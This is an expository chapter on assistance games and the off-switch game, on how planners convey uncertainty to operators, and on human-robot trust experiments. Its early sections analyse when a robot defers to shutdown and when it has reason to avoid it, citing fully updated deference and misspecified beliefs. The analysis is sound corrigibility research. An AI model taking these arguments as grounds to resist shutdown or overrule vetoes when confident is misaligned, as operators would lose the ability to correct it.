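In the shopping task, the operator's objective is part of the hidden state. An *assistance game* generalises this. A person and a robot share one reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H and a_R are their actions and θ describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, and the robot starts with only a probability distribution over it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell introduced this model in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and showed that the best joint behaviour is the solution to a POMDP in which θ is hidden.

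In such a game, everything the person does is evidence about θ. The robot updates its belief after an instruction, a correction or an attempt to switch it off, just as it does after an answer to a question. It has a reason to ask because it is rewarded only for doing what the person really wants.

The same four researchers then studied shutdown with a smaller model, the *off-switch game*. A robot is considering an action whose value to the person, U, it doesn't know. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and let the person decide. A person who knows U and chooses rationally allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative. Waiting therefore gains

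E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E means the average over the robot's belief. This can't be negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative. It is the value of asking a perfect operator.

Suppose an office robot clearing a desk must decide whether to throw away some papers. Throwing them away is worth +10 if their owner wants them gone and −20 if not. The table compares acting at once with waiting for the owner's decision.

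| Robot's probability that the owner wants the papers gone | Act at once | Wait for an owner who never errs | Wait for an owner who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2.0 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| 0.96 | 8.8 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

The robot should always wait for an owner who never errs. If the owner errs 10% of the time, the robot does better to act alone once its belief that the action is good exceeds about 0.947. A veto can have negative value because it is binding, whereas the robot is free to ignore an answer to a question, so the answer can't have negative value before accounting for the burden of asking.

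The robot therefore defers only if it is unsure whether the action is good, believes that the person knows more about this than it does and makes few enough mistakes, and loses little by waiting. The original game assumes that the person has all the relevant information, which may not hold if the robot has seen something the operator hasn't. Garber and co-authors showed in 2024 that when the robot has private information, the best joint policy can have it avoid shutdown even if the person is perfectly rational.

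### Wrong beliefs and fading deference

The off-switch result assumes that the robot's belief about the objective is sound. Ryan Carey argued in 2018 that errors in the robot's model or prior can remove its incentive to obey. Suppose the office robot puts the chance that the owner wants the papers thrown away at 0.99, when the evidence supports only 0.60. It calculates that waiting would lower the expected payoff by 0.8, so it throws the papers away. At a probability of 0.60, the expected payoff is −2 for throwing them away and 4.6 for waiting.

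Telling the robot to stop doesn't fix this if it can still choose whether to comply. It treats the command as evidence from someone who is wrong 10% of the time, so its confidence that it should throw the papers away falls only from 0.99 to 0.917, and it still estimates the value of doing so at 7.5. If the true objective isn't among the possibilities the designer listed, the robot can't learn it from any number of commands.

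The robot also defers less as it learns. After watching the owner clear enough desks, it may become so sure of the objective that it learns nothing from the owner's veto. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Defenders of assistance games can reasonably reply that a robot with a correct, well-supported belief *should* sometimes overrule an accidental veto. But operators need an off switch mainly for cases in which the robot is confident and wrong, and the robot can't identify those cases from its own belief.

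A designer could keep the robot permanently uncertain by capping its belief, but the cap would have to be low. With an operator who errs 10% of the time, the belief could never exceed 0.947, however strong the evidence. It is safer to make the stop command work whatever the planner calculates, and to use the value of information only for deciding when to ask. Even then, the designer must check that the planner doesn't gain by avoiding situations in which the operator would press the switch.

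### How often language-model agents ask

Deployed language-model agents already decide when to consult their operators, usually without calculating the value of an answer. The best data on these agents come from an Anthropic study of its coding agent, Claude Code, and its public API. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on the simplest.

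According to Cosmic, a software vendor, the study found that on the most complex goals the agent asked questions in 16.4% of turns and humans interrupted it in 7.1%. Darwin AI, another vendor, says in its summary, *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents*, that 35% of the agent's stops were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% to gather diagnostic information and 13% to clarify a vague request.

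An agent should generally ask more questions on harder tasks, since they usually leave more to settle. But the figures don't show whether the agent asked when it should have. To judge that, Anthropic would need to know how often an answer changed what the agent did next, and how often the agent guessed wrong without asking. Darwin AI reports that 32% of human interruptions were to supply missing technical context. This suggests that the agent missed some useful questions, since it may have been able to request some of that context.

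Deliberately removing information from test tasks makes it easier to see when a planner should have asked a question but didn't. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a tool for asking the user questions and ran each model 100 times on office tasks with incomplete instructions.

| Model | Runs with at least one question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
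| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

Newer models have since replaced all three, so the size of the difference between them matters more than their ranking. Given the same instructions, one model asked in about half its runs and another never asked. When the agents did ask, they had typically already taken over 40% of their actions, so using the answer may mean redoing work. Not asking may have been reasonable in some runs, because an agent can sometimes find the missing fact in a file, but that is unlikely to explain differences this large.

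A system can sometimes do as well by asking fewer, better-chosen questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model called CLARITI to ask questions about software tasks, favouring those that matter to the result and that the user can answer. CLARITI matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.8% while asking an average of 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. The answerable questions tended to be about behaviour users can see rather than the program's internal state, which they often don't know. In the terms used for human observation providers, the training accounted for both the user's likely accuracy and the importance of the missing fact.

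A model may ask questions more often in one product than in another. *AM-Bench* (2026) adapts 48 tasks so that researchers can remove different pieces of information and combine different models with different *harnesses*, the programs that run the model and give it tools. It reports that the same change of harness can raise one model's success and lower another's. A team that replaces the model or the harness should therefore count again, on its own tasks, how many unnecessary questions the agent asks and how many necessary ones it fails to ask.

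## Turning a belief into a message the operator can use

When a planner stops for the operator's decision, it has to show the operator something, but its full belief is usually unreadable. The office robot's belief covers 4,000 combinations of floor, intersection and heading. Listed 50 to a screen, they would fill 80 screens, and most of the numbers would be irrelevant to the choice of route. The planner can compute much shorter summaries from the same belief, but each is useful for different questions, and in experiments the wrong summary can be no more useful than none.

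### What to compute for one decision

The most obvious summary is the probability of the fact that the decision depends on. The planner adds up the belief over every state in which that fact is true:

Pr(F) = Σ b(s), over all states s in which F is true.

If the robot's route depends only on the floor, the 4,000 numbers reduce to three: 0.48, 0.47 and 0.05.

The planner can also combine the belief with the transition model to get the probability of each outcome of an action. From the Q-values, it can calculate how much worse the next-best action is and at what belief the choice would change. The table gives these figures for the tiger agent after it hears one sound from the left. In the first column, the agent has one action left. In the second, there is no fixed end and the discount factor is 0.95.

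| Summary at a belief of 0.85 | One action left | No fixed end |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the tiger is on the left | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Chance of meeting the tiger behind the right-hand door | 15% | 15% |
| Chance of meeting the tiger behind the left-hand door | 85% | 85% |
| Value of listening, the best action | −1 | 21.4 |
| Value of opening the right-hand door, the next best | −6.5 | 11.9 |
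| Gap between the two | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| Belief above which the agent should open the right-hand door | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The first three rows are the same in both columns, but the agent needs much more confidence before opening a door when it has time to listen. An operator who sees only "85% left" can't tell how close the agent is to acting.

The planner can also work out which observation would change its next action. The next sound will come from the left with probability 0.745, raising the belief to 0.970, or from the right with probability 0.255, lowering it to 0.50. A sound from the right would move the belief about three times as far, but the agent would keep listening. If the task has no fixed end, the agent would open the right-hand door after a sound from the left, even though the belief would move by only 0.12. "One more sound from the left and I will open the right-hand door" is therefore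 a better message than a warning about the largest possible change in the belief, and it gives the operator time to object.

Which summary to show depends on what the operator knows and how long they have to respond. Someone who may have seen the tiger can correct the probability of "left". Someone who knows nothing about the tiger but is responsible for the agent's safety needs to see the 15% chance of meeting it. Someone supervising ten machines could use the value gap to decide which to look at first. Pilots who receive an ACAS X advisory have only seconds, so the system gives them only the action.

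Any error in the model also affects all of these figures, so an operator who knows that the microphone is faulty should rely on the plain observation instead: "I have heard the tiger once, on the left."

### Sentences from the parts of a POMDP

*The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) provides a sentence template for each part of a POMDP. A program fills in the blanks from the current belief and model of a robot that scouts buildings for danger. The last column applies the same templates to the tiger agent at a belief of 0.85.

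| Part of the POMDP | Scout robot | Tiger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen action | "I think the doctor's office is safe." | I will listen again. |
| Belief about the state | "I am 67% confident about this assessment." | I am 85% confident that the tiger is on the left. |
| Transition model | There is a 33% chance of injury without protective gear. | If I open the right-hand door, there is a 15% chance of meeting the tiger. |
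| Observation | "My NBC sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals." | I heard the tiger on the left. |
| Observation model | "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." | My hearing is wrong 15% of the time. |
| Reward | "The protective gear will slow you down a little." | Listening again will delay us a little. |

NBC stands for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. To fill in the chance of injury, the program calculates the probability of injury in each possible state and averages the results, weighting each state by how likely the program believes it is. For the reward template, it calculates the expected effects on the teammate's health and on the mission time separately, then picks a ready-made sentence for each according to whether the effect is good or bad.

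The tiger agent uses the figure 15% in two sentences, once for the chance that the tiger is behind the right-hand door and once for the chance that the agent mishears a sound. After a second sound from the left, the first figure falls to 3%, while the second stays at 15%. An operator who confused the two would think that listening again had not reduced the risk.

The templates work for any POMDP, but a designer has to write strings for the actions, observations and goals of each new task. They don't cover the value gap or the belief at which the choice would change. If the robot's model overstates the camera's accuracy, its messages will understate how often the camera misses gunmen.

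### The reconnaissance experiment

Wang and colleagues tested some of these sentences in an online simulation. Each participant carried out three missions, searching a town of eight buildings with a virtual robot each time. The robot scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous, and the participant then chose whether to put on protective gear. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without the gear died, and the team had to search the whole town again. Putting the gear on and taking it off took 30 seconds each, so wearing it in every building would add eight minutes to a mission.

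The robot had a chemical sensor, a camera and a microphone. One version was always right. The other had a faulty camera that missed armed gunmen, so it sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. The researchers combined these two levels of ability with four kinds of message, which made eight versions of the robot:

- the decision alone;
- the decision with the readings of the chemical sensor and the camera;
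- the decision with the readings of all three sensors;
- the decision with a stated confidence, such as 78%.

The study recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and analysed data from 202 of them. Each participant worked with one version throughout. These are the averages for the robot with the faulty camera.

| | Decision alone | Two sensors | Three sensors | Stated confidence |
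|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed successfully | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| Correct decisions about the gear | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Decisions that followed the robot | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
| Trust in the robot's ability, from 1 to 7 | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Self-rated understanding of its decisions, from 1 to 7 | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |

The two-sensor message made people feel that they understood the robot better, but it did not significantly improve their decisions or their success. If the camera detected no gunmen, participants could not tell whether the building was empty or the camera had missed someone. The third reading, from a microphone, let them check the camera's result, because the microphone could pick up a suspicious conversation even when the camera detected no gunmen.

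A stated confidence worked about as well because the robot had already made that comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot considers its camera 90% accurate and its microphone 80% accurate, and that danger and safety are equally likely beforehand. If both sensors indicate safety, the belief in "safe" is 0.97. If the camera indicates safety and the microphone indicates danger, it is 0.69. The robot calls the building safe in both cases, but the lower number gives the participant a reason to put on the gear. Stated confidence can reveal an error only when other evidence in the belief contradicts it. If the camera were the only sensor that could detect gunmen, the belief would be 0.90 whenever it saw none, even if it had missed one.

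The confidence figure did not show which sensor was faulty. A participant could learn to distrust any recommendation below about 75% without knowing that the camera needed repair. Wang and colleagues were concerned that people who saw only this figure still felt they understood how the robot made its decisions. The experiment measured understanding only through participants' own reports.

Explanations had no statistically significant effect when the robot was always right. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill) reports that participants followed this robot's advice 93.4% of the time when it gave only its decision and 87.8% of the time when it added its confidence. The difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason to check whether showing a confidence figure, such as 78%, leads people to overrule correct recommendations.

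The gains with the unreliable robot are large, but several features of the design weaken the comparison. The researchers excluded 18 people who had left questions unanswered or quit, all from groups that received explanations. If less patient people dropped out of those groups, the remaining participants may have been more careful than those in the group without explanations. The researchers also added the three-sensor and confidence messages in a second round, after the two-sensor message had failed, so they did not randomly assign people across all four messages at once. In that round, they removed a sentence that recommended the gear, so the messages differed in more than one way. Participants risked only simulated deaths, in a task with one kind of fault and two possible choices.

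*Trust Calibration* covers six of the eight versions and 140 people, and many of its averages are identical to those in the larger paper, so it is not an independent replication.

### Follow-up studies

A later experiment gives better evidence for stated confidence, because every participant worked both with and without it. For *Is It My looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues recruited 61 students at a US military school. Each completed eight missions of 15 buildings, with a robot that was wrong about three buildings in every mission. This time a mistake lost the team three minutes instead of forcing a restart, and the team had ten minutes to finish.

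| | Decision alone | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that followed the robot | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69.0% | 85.1% |
| Trust in the robot's ability, from 1 to 7 | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Self-rated understanding, from 1 to 7 | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Correctly named the faulty part | 41.4% | 27.5% |

With the confidence figure, participants were selective, following about 90% of the robot's correct recommendations and about a third of its wrong ones. Without it, they followed about 86% of the correct ones and practically all of the wrong ones. The 78.9% is close to the robot's accuracy of 80%, but that match alone would not show that people trusted the right recommendations, because someone who followed 79% of them at random would be correct only 67% of the time.

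Participants felt they understood the robot better when it stated its confidence, but they were worse at identifying the broken part. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants who were given the confidence figure could rely on it, while the others had to work out what was wrong themselves. A system could show its confidence during the mission and keep the sensor readings for whoever repairs the robot, but the experiment did not test this combination.

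The study also varied the robot's appearance and its response to mistakes. People initially trusted a dog-like robot less than a machine-like one, but the difference disappeared after the first mission. Having the robot admit each mistake and promise to learn from it had no significant effect overall. The robot's behaviour did not change within the mission, so participants never saw it keep the promise.

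The trust ratings in these experiments are harder to interpret than the decisions. In *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues analysed data from 105 people who did the earlier reconnaissance task. Three of the four group sizes match groups in the 2016 experiment, so this is probably a new analysis of some of the same data. By the third mission, trust correlated at 0.54 with how often people made the correct decision, but at only 0.28 with how often they followed the robot. Trust was highest among people who ignored a wrong recommendation and then followed the next correct one.

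A person who makes good decisions may have understood the robot well, or may feel good about the result and give the robot some of the credit. In *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) looked for the second effect in the 2016 data and in a later experiment. The researchers had scripted the robot's readings in advance, so people who worked with the same version got different results only because of their own choices. After adjusting for the robot's version and how often people followed it, Gurney and colleagues found that each additional correct choice was associated with a rating of the robot's benevolence about 0.1 points higher on the seven-point scale, even though the robot had not treated the people who did well any better.

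The 2016 data were inconclusive for ratings of the robot's ability because only 78 participants completed that scale. The result is also a correlation, and attentiveness could affect both participants' choices and their ratings. But it is a good reason for designers to judge a message by whether operators reject wrong recommendations and accept right ones, and to treat a rise in reported trust as weak evidence that the message works.

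### Comparing the plan with the operator's alternative

An operator who disagrees with a plan often has a particular alternative in mind. A *contrastive explanation* compares the planner's policy with that alternative. Reporting the two expected rewards, such as 366 and 150, would show which policy is better but not why. *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg, 2024) divides the reward into features a person can recognise. In its example, a robot searches a grid for a missing person, and the features are finding the person and visiting certain places of interest.

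The method works as follows:

1. The operator draws a different path on the map.
2. The program turns this path into a fixed sequence of actions.
3. For the operator's path and the planner's policy, it calculates how often each feature is expected to occur, averaged over the starting belief and discounted over time.
4. It reports the differences that account for most of the gap in value.

The value of a policy is Σᵢ wᵢμᵢ, where μᵢ is the expected frequency of feature i and wᵢ is its weight in the reward function. This separates what is likely to happen from how much it matters. In the first test case, finding the person is worth 500 and visiting one place of interest is worth 3.

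| | Finding the person | Visiting the place of interest | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's policy | 0.731 | 0.036 | 366 |
| Operator's path | 0.296 | 0.684 | 150 |

In the actual run, the person was in a corner that the operator's path happened to reach sooner. That path would have earned 334, while the planner's policy earned 270. Showing only that run would make the planner look incompetent. The explanation has to include all the places where the person could have been, because the planner did not know the person's location when it chose its policy.

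In a second case, the operator asks why the robot did not visit the most valuable place of interest, and the comparison shows that the battery was too small for the robot to reach it under either plan. The operator could then send a robot with a larger battery.

When the tiger agent assigns a probability of 0.85 to the tiger being behind the left-hand door, an operator would naturally ask, "Why not open the right-hand door now?" The agent could respond by comparing that action with listening until it has heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other.

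| For the current pair of doors | Open now | Listen until one side leads by two |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the reward | 85% | 97% |
| Chance of meeting the tiger | 15% | 3% |
| Further sounds, on average | 0 | 1.7 |
| Expected total reward | −6.5 | +5.0 |

An operator can read this as a choice between a short delay and a much higher risk. The operator can also check the weights, since opening now would be the better of the two plans only if the penalty for meeting the tiger were below about 4, and the planner uses 100. An operator who knows that the real penalty is anywhere near 100 can let the agent listen without knowing the exact figure.

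Kraske and colleagues did not test their explanations on people, and they wrote the example sentences by hand. Their comparison also treats the operator's path as fixed, whatever the robot sees along the way. An operator who draws a route probably intends to change it if the robot spots something, so the method may underrate the operator's plan. For a fair comparison, the operator would have to specify what to do after each important observation, which takes far more effort than drawing a line.

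### Reporting confidence in the planner's own solution

An operator who has to decide whether to send a robot at all may care less about any particular hidden fact than about whether the robot is up to the task. McGinley and Ahmed, in *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making*, describe a framework in which a planner scores itself on five factors:

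- whether it has interpreted the operator's command correctly;
- whether its model fits the real world;
- whether its solution method is good enough for the problem;
- whether the likely outcomes are acceptable;
- how it has performed on similar tasks before.

Outcome assessment starts from the distribution of total reward R that the policy is expected to earn and a minimum acceptable reward R\*. It divides the average surplus above R\* by the average shortfall below it:

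E[max(R − R\*, 0)] / E[max(R\* − R, 0)].

A program then converts the ratio to a score with fixed limits, and the score to a word such as "good". One suitable conversion subtracts the shortfall from the surplus and divides by their sum, which gives a number between −1 and 1. Suppose R\* is 0 and the tiger agent has heard one sound from the left. Opening the right-hand door at once has an average surplus of 8.5 and an average shortfall of 15, for a score of −0.28. Listening until the agent has heard two more sounds from one side than from the other has an average surplus of 8.1 and an average shortfall of 3.1, for a score of 0.45.

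Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, use "bad" for scores between −0.75 and −0.25 and "good" for scores between 0.25 and 0.75. On that scale, the first plan is bad and the second is good. (As printed, their own conversion formula can't give a negative score when R\* is 0, so it would never produce "bad". The experiment presumably used a corrected version.)

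If the agent's hearing is really 65% accurate, the plan to listen until one side leads by two should score −0.60, but the agent would still report "good". The factor for model quality should detect this error, but it is hard to compute. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives working methods only for outcome assessment and solver quality. It discusses model quality, agreement with the user's intent and past experience as problems for future work.

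Solver quality is a score meant to reveal errors in the search. It compares the rewards a fast onboard planner is likely to earn with those of a trusted policy, which engineers compute in advance on more powerful hardware. A learned model predicts the difference for new tasks. The score could have warned the operator about the adventurer whose planner used too few samples.

In an earlier experiment that McGinley and Ahmed summarise, 255 people made 30 decisions about whether to send a delivery truck through a road network where a bandit might catch it. A successful delivery earned 1 point, a capture lost 1 and keeping the truck at home lost 0.25. People who saw the score for likely outcomes, for solver quality or for both earned considerably more points than people who saw neither. The scores had a weaker effect on reported trust and did not speed up decisions.

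Under these rules, a person should send the truck whenever its chance of success is above 37.5%. A label such as "fair" suggests roughly even odds, so the person should send the truck, even though the word may sound like a reason to hold back. Along with the planner's confidence label, the operator therefore needs to know the minimum chance of success that justifies sending the truck.

Conlon and colleagues tested the reports on 155 people who guided a simulated robot past craters and debris. Participants could drive the robot, let it drive itself or abandon the task. Before each task, the robot ran 100 simulations and reported, for example, that it had "good" confidence in reaching the goal. Fewer tasks failed with these reports than without them, though the effect was modest (Cramér's V of 0.22). Participants also abandoned more tasks, so part of the improvement came from giving up on tasks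 that might have failed. Giving up can be the right choice when losing the robot would be expensive. Trust did not rise significantly. The statistical test treated 904 tasks as independent, although each person did several, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported significance suggests.

A report made before departure can also go out of date. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* has the robot reassess itself when events during the task call for it, so that the operator can decide whether to take more control. *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance* (2022) reports the most probable point of failure along with the likelihood of success, so the operator could, for example, take over the controls for one narrow doorway. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023)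 adds a second assessment that estimates whether the robot's prediction of its own success is correct. This could help an operator who has learned that the first figure is sometimes wrong, but it also gives them two probabilities to interpret instead of one.

### Letting the operator edit the belief

Operators often know something the robot doesn't, without being certain of it. An operator may have seen an umbrella in the copy room this morning and think it is probably still there. If the interface accepts only definite facts, the operator has to overstate this belief or leave it out.

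Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt (2025), in *Uncertainty Expression for Human-Robot Task Communication*, compared three ways to enter such knowledge. All of them use a map of the robot's surroundings:

- In the *precision* interface, the user marks possible locations and sets a probability for each with a slider.
- In the *paint* interface, the user paints a heat map, and brighter areas represent higher probabilities.
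- In the *rank* interface, the user marks locations and puts them in order from most to least likely.

The 28 participants, all from the US Naval Research Laboratory, used each interface to tell a robot where it might find an umbrella and the bag to put it in. Lower numbers are better in every row except usability and similarity.

| | Precision | Paint | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usability score, out of 100 | 66.6 | 65.4 | 76.4 |
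| Time taken | 152 s | 141 s | 109 s |
| Similarity to the correct probabilities, out of 1 | 0.80 | 0.73 | – |
| Errors in the order of locations | 1.06 | 2.74 | 1.23 |
| Average length of the robot's plan, in steps | 32.3 | 31.3 | 40.3 |

Ranking was faster and easier than setting probabilities, and it led to about as few ordering errors. Painting was the least accurate because the colour spread to neighbouring places. The inaccuracy did no apparent harm in the simulated search, perhaps because the robot also looked near the places the user had meant.

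Porfirio and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that exact probabilities matter for this kind of task. The differences in plan length between pairs of interfaces were not statistically significant. But they could hardly have found otherwise with their planner, FF-Replan, which uses the probabilities only to visit locations in order from most to least likely. A planner that weighs a long detour against the chance of success needs more than a ranking, because "fourth floor, then seventh" is the same ranking whether the odds are nearly even or ten to one.

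The study also gave participants the correct probabilities and kept them on view, so it tested how well people can enter a belief without testing whether their own beliefs are accurate. An operator who is overconfident about the umbrella can enter that belief precisely and still give the wrong numbers.

A designer must also decide what happens to locations that the operator leaves out. A Bayes filter can never raise the probability of a location that starts at zero. In the simulated search, the robot went on to the remaining locations after trying all of the user's suggestions. A filter can produce the same behavior by reserving a small probability for the omitted locations. The precision interface allows this because the user's probabilities may add up to less than 1.

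When the robot already has a belief, the program has to combine it with the operator's, which can count the same evidence twice. Suppose the tiger agent shows "85% left" and asks for the operator's opinion. The operator, who has heard nothing, copies the 85% from the display. If the agent treats this as independent evidence, it makes the same mistake as counting two microphones that share every error as independent, and it opens the right-hand door too soon. The interface can reduce this risk by asking for the operator's view before showing the agent's belief, or by asking what the operator saw or heard and leaving the calculation to the filter.

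## How operators respond to displayed uncertainty

In the reconnaissance experiments, people who saw the robot's confidence made better decisions and also trusted it more. The two effects don't always go together. Researchers who study displayed uncertainty measure at least four things, and a display can improve one without improving the rest:

- *Trust* is how far operators say they believe in the system.
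- *Reliance* is how often they follow it or leave it in control.
- *Calibrated reliance* is how much more often they follow it when it is right than when it is wrong.
- The *joint decision* is the result that the operator and the system reach together.

When there are only two options, the last three follow from the same numbers. Let p be the probability that the system's recommendation is right, f the share of right recommendations that the operator follows, and g the share of wrong ones. Then

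reliance = pf + (1 − p)g,

calibrated reliance = f − g,

correct decisions = pf + (1 − p)(1 − g).

The table compares four invented operators who work with a system that is right 80% of the time.

| Operator | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Reliance | Calibrated reliance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 80% |
| Follows 80% at random | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 68% |
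| Selective | 90% | 40% | 80% | 50 points | 84% |
| Wary | 70% | 10% | 58% | 60 points | 74% |

The wary operator is the best at telling right advice from wrong, but rejects so much right advice that the machine would do better alone. Under the formulas, which don't include trust, an operator improves this system's result only by rejecting wrong advice at more than four times the rate at which they reject right advice.

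### Drivers who have to take over

Some of the clearest benefits of displaying uncertainty appear in driving-simulator studies. In these studies, the automation drives while the driver does something else, but the driver has to take over if the automation fails. In *Improving the Driver-Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) showed one group of drivers a symbol, a confused face with open palms, when the automation was uncertain. Another group saw no symbol. When the automation failed, drivers who had the symbol kept a longer time to collision, which is the time left before impact if nobody changes speed or direction. They also seemed more aware of the traffic, knew more about the automation's weaknesses, and trusted the automation more.

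Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, replaced the on-off symbol with a graded one. Their 34 participants looked for targets on a tablet while a simulated car drove them along a motorway for 20 minutes. Half of them also saw a display of the car's "heartbeat", which rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute as fog thickened. Near the end, in the thickest fog and seven seconds before it would hit a stopped vehicle, the car signalled the driver to take over.

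| Average at the takeover | No display | Heartbeat display | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 1.64 s | 2.77 s | 0.77 |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 2.45 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² | 0.96 |
| Time until the driver's first input | 2.36 s | 2.09 s | Not significant |

Drivers with the display probably manoeuvred better because they already knew what was around them. They didn't react significantly faster than the other group. Eye tracking supports this explanation. In the last 40 seconds before the request, drivers with the display shifted about 22 percentage points of their viewing time away from the tablet, nearly all of it to the road and the display, while the other group's gaze hardly changed. Drivers with the display also answered more questions about the surrounding traffic correctly when the researchers froze the simulation earlier in the drive.

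Trust ratings changed with the fog only in the group with the display. Those drivers trusted the car less when visibility was poor. They didn't trust it more than the other drivers did when visibility was good, so a researcher looking only for an increase in trust would have missed the display's benefit.

The display also took up drivers' attention. They spent about 12% of their viewing time on it before the takeover, solved fewer search tasks even in clear weather, and reported more effort. They particularly disliked having to keep checking it for changes. Kunze and colleagues contrast their reaction times with those in an earlier study by Helldin and co-authors, who showed the car's competence as seven bars. Drivers who saw the bars took over faster than the control group, although they had spent more time looking away from the road.

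The heartbeat display was never wrong in this experiment. The researchers tied it to the fog by a fixed rule, and the only failure came when the heartbeat was at its maximum. Both groups could also see the fog, so the display may have worked mainly by reminding drivers that fog affects the sensors. The result gives little evidence of how well the display would work in a car whose sensors fail in clear weather, or whose model doesn't detect a problem.

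### Uncertainty that the driver can feel

A tactile display leaves the eyes free. *Feeling Uncertain* (Krüger, Driessen and colleagues, 2020), a study from Delft University of Technology and the Honda Research Institute, tested a belt with 16 small vibrating motors on participants who drove a simulated car themselves. The belt vibrated on the side from which another vehicle was approaching, and more strongly as the time to collision fell. If the sensors detected a vehicle ahead but could not determine its lane, the vibration swept back and forth across the directions of both lanes, conveying the range of possible positions without a number.

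Fourteen drivers used the belt in fog that limited visibility to 33 metres. The table gives the average of their shortest times to contact when they came up behind slower vehicles.

| What the belt signalled in fog | Shortest time to contact |
|---|---|
| Exact lane, but only within 33 m | 1.24 s |
| Uncertain lane from nine seconds away, exact lane within 33 m | 2.59 s |
| Exact lane from nine seconds away | 3.92 s |

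Drivers also reported less workload with the uncertain signal than when the belt gave no signal until 33 metres. They looked in their mirrors more when a vehicle approached from behind. They rated the uncertain signal about as useful and satisfying as the exact one, though 14 people are too few to show that the two are equally good. The exact signal still scored better on measured safety.

This is evidence for giving an early warning even if it is vague. It is weaker evidence for showing uncertainty itself, because the uncertain signal also came much earlier. A driver at 120 km/h closes a 33-metre gap to a vehicle doing 80 km/h in three seconds, so the uncertain signal gave about six seconds' more notice. Separating the two effects would have required a belt that vibrated equally early but always pointed to the likelier lane.

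In rain, when visibility was good for drivers but poor for the sensors, the early signal made no significant difference to workload or satisfaction. Drivers rated it neither useful nor useless. The signal was therefore more useful when they had no better source of information.

*Feeling Uncertain* (Driessen, 2019), a master's thesis on the same experiment, records the participants' comments. One found the uncertain signal very intuitive. Another "could never tell if the device was intentionally conveying uncertainty" or simply couldn't work out the lane. A third wanted the belt in their own car but expected to drive faster with it, which would offset some of the safety gain.

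Other tactile displays signal uncertainty about the automation as a whole. Krüger and colleagues describe an experiment by Kunze and co-authors that combined a light at the edge of the driver's vision with vibration for the highest level of uncertainty. Drivers had a lower workload and took over control better than with a display they had to look at directly. Much of the extra effort in the heartbeat study therefore seems to come from the kind of display rather than the information it conveyed.

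### Confidence scores and what the operator knows

Unlike a driver, an operator who reviews recommendations one by one has to decide whether to accept an answer the system has already proposed. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether a confidence score helps with that decision. They asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In each of 40 cases, participants made their own prediction and then chose between it and the model's. Half of the participants also saw a message such as "correct 8 times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". The researchers had checked that these figures matched the model's real accuracy.

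Without the confidence score, participants switched to the model's answer about equally often whatever its confidence. With the score, they switched considerably more often when confidence was above 80%, and seemed to switch slightly less often when it was below 60%. The pattern was the same when participants had to hand over the decision without seeing the model's answer, which is closer to the position of an operator who leaves a robot in control. The score therefore helped participants match their reliance to the model's confidence, but it didn't significantly improve the final predictions.

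The participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for them, so they could offer little help where it was weak. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time in easy cases and 60% in hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. The next table shows what happens if the operator takes over every hard case.

| Operator's own accuracy in hard cases | System alone | Operator decides the hard cases |
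|---|---|---|
| 55%, from the same information | 75% | 72.5% |
| 75%, from additional information | 75% | 82.5% |

A perfectly calibrated score would show operators which cases are hard, but an operator should act on it only if they have information the robot lacks. In the example of the lost office robot, an operator who saw it leave the lift has such information, while one who sees only the robot's own blurred camera image does not.

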